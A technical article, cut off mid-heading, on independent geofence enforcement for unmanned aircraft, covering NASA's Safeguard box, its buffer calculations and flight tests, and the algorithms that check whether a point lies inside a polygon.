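# Runtime geofence enforcement in unmanned aircraft: NASA Safeguard, ICAROUS, ASTM F3269 and the question of weapons

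## Why an aircraft needs a second system to enforce a boundary

A geofence is a boundary that an aircraft must stay inside or outside. Operators of unmanned aircraft (drones) use geofences to define stay-in regions, such as a farmer's field, and stay-out regions, such as the airspace around an airport. The onboard software represents each region as a closed polygon in map coordinates, with a minimum and maximum altitude. Enforcing the geofence means comparing the aircraft's position with the polygon throughout the flight and acting when the aircraft gets too close to an edge, for instance by ignoring the pilot's command, flying back to the launch point or cutting power to the motors.

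Many drones can already enforce a boundary in some form. It is harder to make the boundary hold when the drone's own flight software has failed, or is so complicated that nobody can show in advance what it will do. Most of the engineering work on this problem concerns civil aircraft, but the problem also matters for armed ones. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. A limit on where such a weapon may fly or strike is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it.

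The failure engineers worry about most is a fly-away, in which the aircraft stops obeying its pilot and its programmed route and keeps going. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe a well-known example in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. An MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, became unresponsive during a test on 2 August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C. A geofence also helps when pilots cross boundaries unknowingly or on purpose. The US Forest Service reported 15 drone intrusions that complicated aerial firefighting in the 2014 and 2015 wildfire seasons.

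### Geofences inside the autopilot

*Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (Stevens and Atkins, 2016) describes how popular geofencing systems worked at the time. On DJI drones, the pilot could set a maximum height of 20 to 500 metres and a maximum radius of 15 to 500 metres. In the default flight mode, the aircraft stopped before it reached these limits, and it also stopped at the edge of no-fly zones on a list that DJI maintained. Some DJI aircraft also had a simpler mode that flew without GPS. In that mode only the height limit worked, because the software had no position to compare with the radius or the no-fly zones.

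ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, acted only after the aircraft had crossed the fence, so operators needed to leave a buffer for momentum. On multicopters, the pilot could override the automatic return. The software then set new boundaries at 20-metre intervals until the aircraft was 100 metres past the original fence, when it commanded a landing. This is a reasonable way to deal with a careless pilot, but it does little if the autopilot itself fails.

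An aircraft needs a second system because the geofence is built into the autopilot. In what Stevens and Atkins call a "single-string" system, a navigation function estimates the aircraft's position, a guidance function decides where to go next, and a controller turns that decision into motor commands. The geofence is a switch inside the guidance function that reads the autopilot's position estimate and substitutes a different command if the estimate is too close to the edge or beyond it.

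Suppose a geofence shares the autopilot's processor and satellite receiver. If a building reflects the satellite signals, the receiver may place the aircraft 50 metres too far west. The autopilot steers by that wrong position, and the geofence checks the same position against its polygon. It finds the aircraft inside and does nothing while the real aircraft crosses the eastern edge. If the processor freezes, the code that would detect the boundary stops along with the code that steers. A bug in the geofence can also disrupt an autopilot that was otherwise working.

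In *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst of NASA's Langley Research Center called the reliability of commercial geofences "unknown (at best) and inadequate (at worst)". They added that moving the fence to its own computer solves only part of the problem if both computers still rely on GPS. Satellite signals can weaken, bounce off structures or be blocked by obstacles, and these faults affect every satellite receiver on the aircraft in much the same way.

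Stevens and Atkins proposed a geofence with its own sensors, processor and software, and showed in simulation that it could do what the built-in fences did. However, their fence still passed its corrections to the autopilot's controller, and it had no landing function or kill switch for an aircraft that did not follow them. Such a fence still works if navigation fails, but not if the controller fails. To handle both failures, it needs its own way of bringing the aircraft down.

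### The Simplex architecture

Software engineers had run into a more general version of this problem two decades earlier. Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and Michael Gagliardi, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wanted to build dependable systems out of cheap commercial components, but vendors kept replacing those components with new versions that had bugs. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) reviewed their solution, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex component that nobody fully trusts with a simple one that people have good grounds to trust. The complex component does the work, and the simple one takes over when things start to go wrong. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, wrote that the system keeps the safety of the simple part while gaining the features of the complex part.

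Sorting a list shows how a second system can make up for faults in the first. A programmer has a new sorting program that is fast but may have bugs, and an old one that is slow but has been proved correct. The system runs the new program and checks that the output is the same list in the right order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails, the old program sorts the list. The final output is therefore correct whatever bugs the new program has, though it may arrive late.

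An aircraft is less forgiving than a list, because no one can rerun a boundary crossing. The simple component has to take over while it can still rescue the situation, and this needs a more careful definition of "safe" than "inside the fence". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, provide one. Let $x$ be the state of the aircraft, meaning its position, velocity and so on. The constraint set $C_A$ contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment, which for a geofence is every state inside the boundary. The safe set $C_S$ is a smaller set within it, with the property that a system that starts in $C_S$ stays there:

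$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in $C_A$, but it can't stop in time, so it is not in $C_S$.

The size of the safe set depends on the rescue manoeuvre. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second needs $v^2/2a$, or 22.5 metres, to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If its motors are cut at a height of 100 metres instead, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels about 68 metres horizontally before it hits the ground, ignoring wind and air resistance. A monitor that relies on cutting power therefore has to act roughly three times as far from the boundary. A fence that acts only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary, as ArduPilot's did, cannot guarantee that the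 aircraft stays inside it.

### Assurance before flight and assurance during it

Aviation regulators traditionally ask for design-time assurance, which is evidence, collected before a component goes into use, that it is reliable enough. The evidence comes from a disciplined development process, testing and analysis. The amount required depends on the component's design assurance level, a letter from A to E that grades the rigour of the work and isn't a measured failure rate. Engineers choose the letter by asking what could happen if the component misbehaved. Level A is for components that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, B for a hazardous one, C for a major one and D for a minor one, while E is for components whose failure has no effect on safety. On this basis, Young, Dill and colleagues aimed for the strictest treatment of their own geofence data in *SAFEGUARD*, a follow-up paper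 that shares its main title with the earlier one.

Commercial aviation requires the worst failures to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can demonstrate this by flying an aircraft and counting the accidents, which is why the development work is graded.

Commercial drone autopilots mostly lack this kind of evidence. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues note that the few that meet aviation standards cost much more, and that some of the most popular ones are open source, which makes it harder to vouch for how their code was developed. Such evidence is even harder to produce for newer control software. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, state that the traditional techniques are not equipped for the unpredictability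 of non-deterministic systems. Hobbs and colleagues similarly note that neural networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

The alternative is runtime assurance, which keeps the system safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. Simplex is one form of it. The monitor checks where the aircraft is and where it is heading, not how the main controller reached its decision, so developers can rewrite the controller or replace it with a neural network without verifying the monitor again. The monitor is also easier to verify because it only has to satisfy the safety rule, not carry out a mission such as spraying a crop.

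This scheme still requires design-time assurance, but for the monitor and the recovery action instead of the autopilot. Both must meet the high assurance level, which may be feasible because they are small. The industry standard ASTM F3269, for example, follows this division between an unassured function and the assured parts around it.

An independent monitor can make escapes much rarer, but faults it shares with the autopilot can remove much of that benefit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the autopilot loses control once in 1,000 flight hours and a fully independent fence fails to act on one in 10,000 of those occasions. The aircraft then escapes about once in 10 million hours. If one in ten of the autopilot's failures, such as a frozen processor or a bad GPS fix, also disables the fence, the aircraft escapes about once in 10,000 hours, or a thousand times as often. Improving the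 fence's own code would not lower that rate.

The same arithmetic explains why Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. An autopilot that loses control every hour needs the geofence to work each time. Their guarantees also depend on mathematical models of the aircraft, and no longer hold if the real aircraft behaves too differently from its model.

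### The rotorcraft studies and the two assertions

The Safeguard researchers drew on two NASA studies to argue that a regulator should accept a cheap autopilot with a good geofence in place of a good autopilot. One, *Design Requirements for Unmanned Rotorcraft used in Low-Risk Concepts of Operation* (Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues, 2016), looked at the DP-14, an unmanned helicopter made by Dragonfly Pictures with two rotors and a maximum takeoff weight of about 1,000 lb. The aircraft was far over the 55 lb limit in Part 107, the US rules for small drones, but it relied too much on ordinary commercial parts to meet the standards for crewed helicopters.

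The researchers first considered using the DP-14 to spray patches of crops in fields of up to 160 acres. The aircraft would stay below 400 feet and inside an operational boundary around the field, with an absolute containment boundary just beyond it, and the operator would keep people out of the field. The researchers listed the hazards of this operation, then checked whether each of the 260 requirements in Part 27, the US airworthiness rules for normal-category helicopters, addressed any of them. In a second study they did the same for the DP-14 carrying cargo through uninhabited corridors less than 60 miles long, using a route between Nuiqsut and Deadhorse in Alaska as the example.

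| What the researchers did with the 260 helicopter rules | Crop spraying | Cargo delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as written | 11 | 17 |
| Kept with small changes | 56 | 59 |
| Merged into four broader requirements | 74 | 80 |
| Dropped | 119 | 104 |

The first study dropped nearly half the rules, and only a few returned for a longer, higher and faster operation. (Some of the difference between the columns comes from changes the researchers made in between to cover other types of helicopter.) The purpose of the merged rules also changed, from preventing a crash to stopping the rotors from coming apart and the engine or fuel from exploding, because flying debris could hurt someone outside the field. In *Expanding the Envelope of UAS Certification*, Maddalon, Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes the rotors disconnect from a failed engine. The rule protects passengers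 in a normal helicopter, and the researchers preferred to keep it for the sprayer to protect bystanders.

Dill, Young and Hayhurst took two assertions from this line of work. The first is that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself catastrophic. The rules treat the loss of a crewed aircraft as a catastrophe because it puts everyone on board in danger of death, but with nobody on board, the harm depends on what the aircraft hits. The second is that safety standards can be much simpler for an unmanned aircraft that stays where it can do little harm. Part 107 already works this way: it bars small drones from flying over uninvolved people, out of the pilot's sight or, in most cases, above 400 feet, and in return it does not require an airworthiness certificate.

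Together, the assertions make nearly everything depend on containment, meaning keeping the aircraft within its approved volume even when something on it fails. The field is empty, so a crash inside it is harmless, and the autopilot, engine and structure can all be mediocre. But a mediocre autopilot will sometimes steer the aircraft out of the field, and with the other rules gone, little except the fence would stop it. The international drone-rulemaking group JARUS defined a catastrophic failure as one that could kill one or more people. Maddalon and colleagues report that the NASA team added the complete loss of safety margins, with a fly-away as the example. Under this definition, a fly-away is catastrophic even if it hurts nobody, while destroying the aircraft inside its field might not count as a safety event at all. That puts containment in the same class as the most critical systems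 on an airliner, and Hayhurst and colleagues judged most existing geofences, especially those inside autopilots, probably not reliable enough for it.

Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the aircraft must also avoid other aircraft, since a geofence does not stop a crop duster from flying into the field, and that debris must not reach people nearby, which requires a buffer inside the boundary. Someone must keep walkers and farm workers out of the field. Under these conditions, the aircraft's weight made little difference to the requirements, which is surprising for a 1,000 lb aircraft but follows from the assumption that nobody is underneath.

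The studies also covered only civil, remotely piloted aircraft over nearly empty land, leaving out military flights and fully autonomous aircraft. They proposed a set of requirements but did not result in an approved aircraft. They established that the containment system has to be very good, but not how good, because they left reliability and design assurance requirements out of scope. The researchers' colleagues at Langley aimed for the strictest aviation standards when they built Safeguard, an independent box that warns the autopilot and then ends the flight.

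## NASA Safeguard: an independent box that warns and then ends the flight

Safeguard is a small computer that an operator attaches to a drone to enforce a geofence. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built the first prototype in 2015. The box has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors, altimeter, processor and battery, and takes no data from the drone in flight. It compares its own estimate of the drone's position with polygons that the operator loaded before take-off. One of its two output lines warns the autopilot that a boundary is close, and the other triggers a separate device that ends the flight, usually by cutting power to the motors. In Simplex terms, the autopilot is the complex component and Safeguard is the simple one.

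### Three boundaries around every region

An operator can load one stay-in region and any number of stay-out regions. Each region is a polygon, and its edge is a hard boundary that stays fixed for the whole flight. Dill and colleagues count any crossing of a hard boundary as a failure of the system, whatever the autopilot was doing.

Safeguard also calculates two boundaries on the permitted side of the hard one, both of which move during the flight. The terminate boundary lies at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after its flight is cut short. The warning boundary lies farther back, at a distance ρε, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator can adjust. *Assured Geo-Containment System for Unmanned Aircraft* (Dill, Smalling and colleagues, 2019), the NASA patent on the design, gives 1.25 as an example. A drone that crosses the terminate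 boundary has failed to turn away after the warning, so the designers treat it as out of control.

The distance ε depends mainly on speed and height. If the motors stop while a drone is flying level at speed $v$ and height $h$, and air resistance and wind are negligible, the drone falls for $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds and moves forward by

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

before it hits the ground. Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

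| Speed when the power goes off | Distance travelled in a fall from 15 m | Distance travelled in a fall from 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.5 m | 4.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 8.7 m | 12.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 14.0 m | 19.8 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance, and doubling the height adds about 40 per cent. A fixed buffer would have to be wide enough for the fastest and highest flight the operator might make, wasting space on all the others. A moving buffer lets a slow, low drone fly close to the fence.

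The formula also gives the time the autopilot has to react. With ρ at 1.25, the strip between the warning and terminate boundaries is a quarter of $d$ wide, so a drone flying straight at the fence crosses the strip in a quarter of the fall time. From 30 metres, that is 0.6 seconds at any speed. An autopilot that starts braking in time has more room to stop, because ε shrinks as the drone slows and the terminate boundary moves back towards the fence. An operator whose autopilot responds slowly needs a larger ρ.

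The calculation Safeguard used in flight is more cautious than the formula. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) lists its four parts. Safeguard first computes the fall, with drag as an option, after adding some speed in case the drone was accelerating at the moment of the cut. It then adds an allowance for GPS position error, a landing buffer that the operator types in, and a small allowance for smoothing the corners of the polygon. The extra speed is the operator's chosen acceleration multiplied by 0.55 seconds, the time the program takes to run, so a setting of 2 metres per second squared adds 1.1 metres per second.

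The shape of the danger area also depends on the type of aircraft. Dill and colleagues simulated a 10 lb multicopter that lost power while hovering at 400 metres, and found that it could land nearly the same distance away in every direction. A small fixed-wing aircraft flying at 80 knots could come down only in a fan-shaped area ahead of it.

### The signals and the position sources

The warning line normally goes to the autopilot, which may turn, slow down or land. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that does not need a working autopilot. Each output passes through an optical isolator, which carries the signal as light and stops the drone's electrical signals from travelling back into the box. Safeguard also sends a data message with the direction and distance to the nearest boundary. An autopilot can use this to plan around the fence, but containment does not depend on it.

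At start-up, both lines are in a "violation" state. They change to "compliant" only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone meets every rule, so a drone with no position fix or no boundary file cannot take off. If the lines instead started as "compliant" and changed only when Safeguard found a problem, a drone could fly with a monitor that had never started properly.

Safeguard's position estimate has to be better than the autopilot's, or the monitor would be the less reliable of the two. The design therefore allows for two independent sources. One is GPS combined with inertial sensors, and the other is Locata, a commercial system of small ground transmitters that works without satellites. Locata only covers areas where its transmitters are installed, and in 2016 Dill and colleagues knew of no alternative to GPS that was both global and dependable enough.

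In the patent, Safeguard's response to a navigation fault depends on where the drone might be. Safeguard draws a region of possible error around each position estimate. If one of the two position sources fails and the other still shows the drone safely inside, Safeguard warns the autopilot, which lands the drone. The same happens if the sources disagree badly but their combined error region lies within the terminate boundary. If that region touches the terminate boundary, Safeguard ends the flight.

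The version that Geuther and colleagues flew was cruder, ending the flight if either source failed, if the two disagreed too much or if the drone exceeded its altitude limits. Both sources used GPS, so comparing them could reveal a broken receiver but not a problem with the satellite signals themselves. Someone could bring the drone down by jamming GPS, or steer it out of its permitted area by feeding both receivers the same false position, which would cause no disagreement to detect. Bringing the drone down is acceptable over an empty field, but letting it leave the area defeats the purpose of the box, which is why the original design called for a source that does not use GPS.

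### Ways to end a flight

The termination device is the one part of Safeguard that an operator cannot simply move from one drone to another, because it has to suit the aircraft. On an electric multicopter, cutting a battery cable is enough, and Dill and colleagues suggest using electrically triggered cable cutters like those used by bomb-disposal teams. On a drone with a fuel engine, the device can choke the fuel line.

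A glider or flying wing is harder to bring down because it may travel a long way without power. The device can make it drop quickly by pushing the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft) fully in opposite directions and the rudder fully to one side. For this, the actuators need wiring and power separate from the autopilot's, which is much more work than cutting a cable.

An unpowered fall may itself endanger people below or nearby. For such areas, Dill and colleagues mention stopping the motors and releasing a parachute. A parachute slows the fall, which gives the wind more time to carry the aircraft, so the buffer would need to be wider.

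### Boundary data, software and hardware

A monitor that works perfectly will still let a drone leave its permitted area if someone has entered the wrong boundary. The Safeguard team therefore treated the boundary as safety-critical data and adopted the standards that airlines use for navigation databases and airport maps. One of these, DO-200B, requires evidence about seven qualities of the data: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. Traceability, for example, means that an auditor can follow a corner point from the aircraft back to the person who surveyed it. The assurance level grades how confident the developer is that the data was not corrupted in storage or transmission.

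The highest of the three assurance levels usually accompanies software at design assurance levels A and B. The team assumed this level for its research but expected the requirement to vary with the risk of each mission. The polygon could come from the operator's own survey or from an authorised data service. These standards help ensure that the polygon on the aircraft matches the place the operator meant, but the operator still has to judge whether that place is safe to fly over.

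The patent adds checks that the computer runs before take-off. Each boundary polygon's corners must be in counterclockwise order, and every edge must have a minimum length. Edges that are not neighbours may not cross or come too close to each other, and neighbouring edges may not meet at a very sharp angle, such as less than 3 degrees. If a polygon fails a check, the motors stay off. Safeguard also compares the planned route with the boundaries. It disables the motors if the route crosses a hard boundary and warns the operator if the route only enters the buffer.

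The researchers developed the software under NASA's Class B process, which applies to mission-critical spacecraft without a crew. The process called for documented requirements, a risk assessment, and extensive testing and quality checks. Dill and colleagues describe this work as similar but not identical to that required by DO-178C, the standard for airliner software. The team also used computer-checked proofs for parts of the boundary check.

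Testing covered some of what the proofs did not. In one simulation, the researchers placed a million random points on a map with one stay-in region and three stay-out regions, and the software classified every point correctly. Later they compared the flight code with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons, using 200 test points for each. Rounding in the code can make the two disagree slightly, so they checked that any disagreement occurred only very close to an edge.

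There was far less evidence that the hardware was reliable. Several components were commercial products with no reliability estimates, and by 2017 the team had done little to make the box rugged. This limits what anyone can claim for the whole system, because a well-tested program cannot stop a drone if its processor fails. The designers' list of hazards includes failures of the termination device, the connectors and the battery. They recommended developing the termination device to aviation standards and using a battery that could last at least three times as long as the expected flight.

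### The 2017 flights

Young and colleagues tested Safeguard with an octocopter over the Langley campus. They flew many of the tests close to buildings to see how well the box worked with poor GPS.

In one series of flights, the researchers drew a rectangular stay-in region over a road and flew the octocopter back and forth across its edge. Safeguard was not connected to anything else on the aircraft, so it could not prevent the crossings. The researchers compared its outputs with the drone's position and found no false alarms or missed detections. The warnings came at different distances from the edge depending on the drone's speed, as designed.

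This is good evidence that the software does what its designers meant, but it gives little indication of how often the software would fail. The paper does not report the number of crossings. If a test has no errors in $n$ independent attempts, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Even a hundred crossings without an error would be compatible with an error about every 33 crossings. The tests also could not show whether the buffer was wide enough, because nobody ended a flight to see where the drone would land.

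In the next tests, Safeguard controlled the octocopter's response to the boundary. The octocopter flew along another road, 30 metres above the ground at 8 metres per second, on a route that led into a stay-out zone above an intersection. The warning line now triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away from the boundary, and the terminate line triggered an automatic landing.

With all systems working, the octocopter turned back from the zone three times, and each time the autopilot tried again to complete its route. The second and third approaches were slower, so the drone got closer to the zone before the warning came. Safeguard kept the drone out of the zone but had no way to make the autopilot abandon the route.

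For the last test, the researchers made the autopilot ignore all input, including the warning, to imitate a fly-away. The drone continued to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered the landing before the drone reached the zone. This showed that the terminate boundary could work when the autopilot ignored the warning. However, the drone landed under power, because the team did not want to wreck an aircraft in every test. A controlled landing needs working motors and something to keep the drone level, and a real autopilot failure might take away both. The test also did not check the fall calculation, because a landing drone follows a different path from a falling one.

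### Cutting the power

A competition led to the test of the fall calculation. NASA planned the Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration, or SAND, for small businesses whose drones would search a simulated disaster area without a pilot. Each drone would carry Safeguard, which would keep the aircraft inside its boundary and record its track for scoring. The organisers chose Darling Stadium in Hampton, Virginia, and marked out a search area of 50 by 50 metres in the middle. The nearest part of the stay-in boundary was about 27 metres from the edge of that area.

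Geuther and colleagues prepared for the event on a copy of the site at Langley. They made 48 flights totalling four hours, two of which ended in real power cuts. They flew at 2 and 5 metres per second and at heights of 15 and 30 metres, and found that a drone could search the whole area at the faster speed and greater height without triggering a termination.

The flights also showed that accuracy depends on where the GPS antennas are mounted. The team first put them on a lower tray, under other parts of the drone. Moving them to the top deck reduced the position and altitude errors by "approximately 500% and 200%", according to the report. An error cannot shrink by more than 100 per cent, so the figures presumably mean that the errors had been several times larger on the lower tray. Even boundary software that had been proved correct would have used those inaccurate positions.

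To cut the power, the team built a small interface unit between Safeguard and a pyrotechnic wire cutter on the motor cable. In normal flight, Safeguard holds a relay closed. When the relay opens, the interface unit fires the cutter. The engineers considered switching the motor current with a large relay, but a relay that could carry that much current would have been heavy and might have overheated. They cut power only to the motors, so the autopilot could keep recording during the fall.

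They tested the unit in stages. On six flights, a termination signal only turned on a light. On two more, it fired a cutter through a loose wire that did not power anything. They then connected the cutter to the motor cable of a Tarot X6, a six-rotor drone.

The Tarot was meant to search the area and then fly towards the southwest boundary. But when the operator switched from manual to automatic flight, the drone unexpectedly shot upwards and its autopilot entered a landing failsafe, an emergency mode in which it descended without holding its position. A wind of about 8 knots carried it west towards the boundary. The safety pilot tried to take back control, but Safeguard cut the motors first, and the drone fell from about 39 metres and came down inside the boundary.

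This accident is stronger evidence for Safeguard than any of the planned tests. The autopilot's emergency procedure was taking the drone towards the fence while a human pilot tried to help, and Safeguard still acted in time. Nobody had arranged the drone's height, speed or direction. But it is only one event, and the team had to estimate the landing spot from the last recorded positions and photographs, because Safeguard lost power on impact before it had saved the end of its log.

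The accident also showed that the fall calculation underestimated how far the drone would travel. The team had set the assumed accelerations to 2 metres per second squared and the landing buffer to zero. With those settings, the fall part of the calculation comes to about 15 metres, but the drone travelled about 18. It still stayed inside the boundary, perhaps because of the allowances for position error and polygon edges.

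For the second cut, the researchers used an eight-rotor DJI S1000 and raised the assumed horizontal acceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The drone searched the area and headed for the southwest boundary at 4.9 metres per second, and Safeguard cut the motors at a height of about 28.5 metres. The drone travelled about 15 metres forward and fell into a net the team had set out. NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, an article for the public, quotes the engineer Lou Glaab calling the aircraft "damaged but considered potentially repairable". The article describes only this successful demonstration, not the earlier accident.

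### How NASA arrived at a ten-metre buffer

The two falls let Geuther and colleagues estimate how far the wind carries a falling drone. The simple formula gives 12.4 metres for a drone at the competition limits of 30 metres and 5 metres per second. The Tarot had travelled 6.1 metres farther than a calculation without drag or wind predicted, in a wind of about 8 knots. The S1000 had travelled 3.1 metres farther in about 6 knots. After adjusting both results to a fall from 30 metres, the researchers got 0.59 and 0.54 metres of extra travel per knot, or 0.57 on average. The competition would allow winds of up to 15 knots, so the total became

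$$12.4 + 0.57 \times 15 \approx 12.4 + 8.6 = 21.0 \text{ metres}$$

They rounded the wind allowance up to a landing buffer of 10 metres. This made the total 22.4 metres, which is 4.6 metres less than the 27-metre gap at the stadium.

Air resistance, which the formula leaves out, explains part of the extra distance. Drag slows a drone's forward motion, but it also slows the fall, which gives the wind more time to push the drone. Without drag, a fall from 28.5 metres would take 2.4 seconds, but the S1000 took about 3. Both drones reached a top falling speed of about 16 or 17 metres per second. The effect would be much larger from 120 metres, roughly the legal ceiling for small drones in the United States. The formula gives a fall of 5 seconds from that height, but a drone that falls no faster than 17 metres per second needs at least 7. The ten-metre buffer therefore applies only to low flights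 like those in the competition.

The researchers also ran a tool from an earlier NASA project that predicts where a terminated aircraft will land. For the worst allowed conditions, it gave 20 metres for the Tarot and 18 for the S1000. They then varied the drag by 20 per cent and the wind by 2 knots in either direction, and the longest fall was 22.5 metres. Geuther and colleagues conclude that both methods support a ten-metre buffer as conservative, which seems a little generous. The longest simulated fall slightly exceeds the 22.4 metres that the buffer allows for, and the researchers had fitted both methods to the same two crashes, so their agreement adds little support. They also had no data from winds above about 8 knots, and the tool assumes a steady fall, which they acknowledge does not happen just after a power cut.

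A wider buffer would have used up the flying space. The report recommends keeping the assumed accelerations at 2 metres per second squared as well as the ten-metre buffer. At the competition limits, those accelerations increase the fall part of the calculation from 12.4 to about 15.8 metres, so Safeguard would cut the power about 26 metres from the fence, before allowing for GPS error. A drone that reached the edge of the search area at full speed, heading straight out, would have had about a metre left before the power was cut.

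The organisers later moved the competition to the Langley Speedway, a race track in Hampton where the gap was about 40 metres, which would have made the problem much less severe. However, the team never flew with the larger boundary, and the report, published in September 2020, still recommended flight tests of the final settings.

### What Safeguard leaves to others

Safeguard does not ensure that a drone completes its mission. A drone that spends its whole flight repeatedly approaching a stay-out zone and turning back meets every requirement Safeguard enforces. Safeguard also does not choose manoeuvres. Dill and colleagues write that it is not designed to decide during flight on the "best course of action in a given context". The operator or the airspace regulator decides before take-off what the warning and terminate lines will trigger.

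This restriction is deliberate, because a system that picks the best escape route has to consider wind, obstacles, other aircraft and remaining battery, and each adds code that someone has to verify. The researchers planned to pair Safeguard with ICAROUS, another NASA project, which could steer the drone but lacked Safeguard's independence and high assurance.

Safeguard also has no information about people on the ground, so it will cut the power at the terminate boundary even if someone has wandered underneath. This is acceptable only if the operator has kept the area clear, which is the condition on which NASA's researchers justified cheap autopilots. An unnecessary termination over an empty field would lose an aircraft, but over a town it could kill someone, so an operator there would want a gentler termination method and fewer conditions that trigger it.

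### The competition and the search for a licensee

NASA seems never to have held the SAND competition. GPS World's *NASA Langley opens registration for SAND Challenge* gave the date as May 2020. NASA later moved it to August and offered a grand prize of $20,000. By September, a closeout report by Geuther and colleagues described the event as postponed, and NASA does not appear to have set another date. Without the competition, the project lost a chance to put Safeguard on drones that its developers had not built and to collect feedback from the people flying them.

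NASA was still looking for a manufacturer in 2024. In Tech Briefs (2018), a magazine that publicises NASA inventions, the agency was "actively seeking licensees" for a prototype that weighed about a pound. The patent followed in November 2019. NASA advertised the technology again in its *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2022), a notice on the US government's contracting website, and in its *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2024), with responses due by April 2025. The prototype still weighed about a pound, although in 2016 the team had been aiming for half that, in a box of one by two by three inches.

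These notices do not rule out that someone took a licence, since NASA was also offering non-exclusive ones. But as of 2026 there is no public sign that any company sells Safeguard or any operator uses it routinely, so it is best described as a tested research prototype.

In the notices, NASA advertises Safeguard as taking action "to guarantee the perimeters are not breached" and as substantially outperforming embedded geofences. The published flight tests support a narrower claim: Safeguard gave correct signals in the boundary-crossing series, and two drones came down inside the fence after real power cuts, in light winds. Neither the 2017 flights nor the SAND flights compared Safeguard with an embedded geofence on the same route.

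The 2024 notice also states that NASA cannot license the software needed to run the system, and that the licensee must write it or buy it elsewhere. The Class B documentation and testing apply to NASA's own program, so a manufacturer that licensed the patented method would have to produce its own evidence that its software works.

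## PolyCARP: proving that the boundary check is correct

Geofence software starts by deciding whether the drone's position lies inside a polygon. A person can see the answer on a map, but a program has to calculate it from the drone's coordinates and a list of the polygon's corners. If the program gets this wrong, a device like Safeguard could cut the drone's power while it is well inside its permitted area, or do nothing as the drone leaves it.

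Geofences mostly use one of two methods, ray casting or the winding number. Both can be illustrated with a five-cornered field, its corners given in metres east and north of a starting point: A (0, 0), B (100, 0), C (120, 50), D (100, 100) and E (0, 100). The field is a square whose eastern side bulges out to a blunt point at C.

### Ray casting

Ray casting draws a line from the drone to infinity in a fixed direction and counts the edges it crosses. Each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or back again, and the far end is always outside. An odd count therefore means the drone is inside. From a drone at (50, 20), a line due east crosses only the edge BC, so the drone is inside. From (-30, 20), the line crosses EA and then BC, so the drone is outside.

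If the first drone moves north to (50, 50), level with C, the line passes exactly through that corner, which belongs to both BC and CD. A program that tests each edge separately counts two crossings and classifies the drone as outside the field, although it is in the middle.

One remedy is to count an edge only if one end is above the line and the other is level with it or below. This rule appears in the code of the open-source 3D viewer FreeWRL. BC runs from 0 to 50 metres north, so neither end is above the line and it does not count. CD runs from 50 to 100 and does count. The total is one, so the drone is inside. If the line only touches the tip of a polygon, the rule counts both edges that meet there or neither, so the total stays even.

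Stevens, Rastgoftar and Atkins (2017), in *Specification and Evaluation of Geofence Boundary Violation Detection Algorithms*, instead move an awkward corner sideways by a small distance before counting. They also mention counting each edge at such a corner as half a crossing. Taken literally, this second method works at C but fails at a grazed tip, where the two halves add up to one crossing and a drone outside the boundary is classified as inside.

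### The winding number

The winding number is the number of times the boundary goes around the drone, which is once if the drone is inside and zero if it is outside. NASA's version calculates this without measuring angles. It divides the map into four quadrants centred on the drone and goes through the boundary's edges in order. An edge scores +1 if it leads counterclockwise into the next quadrant, -1 if it does so clockwise, and 0 if it stays in the same quadrant. If an edge leads to the opposite quadrant, a further calculation finds which side of the drone it passes, and the edge scores +2 or -2. A full counterclockwise circuit adds up to 4.

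A corner level with the drone needs no special treatment, because the rules count a corner due east as north-east and one due west as north-west. The table gives worked examples for two drones level with C, one in the middle of the field and one 30 metres beyond the corner.

| Edge | Seen from (50, 50) | Score | Seen from (150, 50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | SW to SE | +1 | SW to SW | 0 |
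| B to C | SE to NE | +1 | SW to NW | -1 |
| C to D | NE to NE | 0 | NW to NW | 0 |
| D to E | NE to NW | +1 | NW to NW | 0 |
| E to A | NW to SW | +1 | NW to SW | +1 |
| Total | | 4 (inside) | | 0 (outside) |

### What NASA proved

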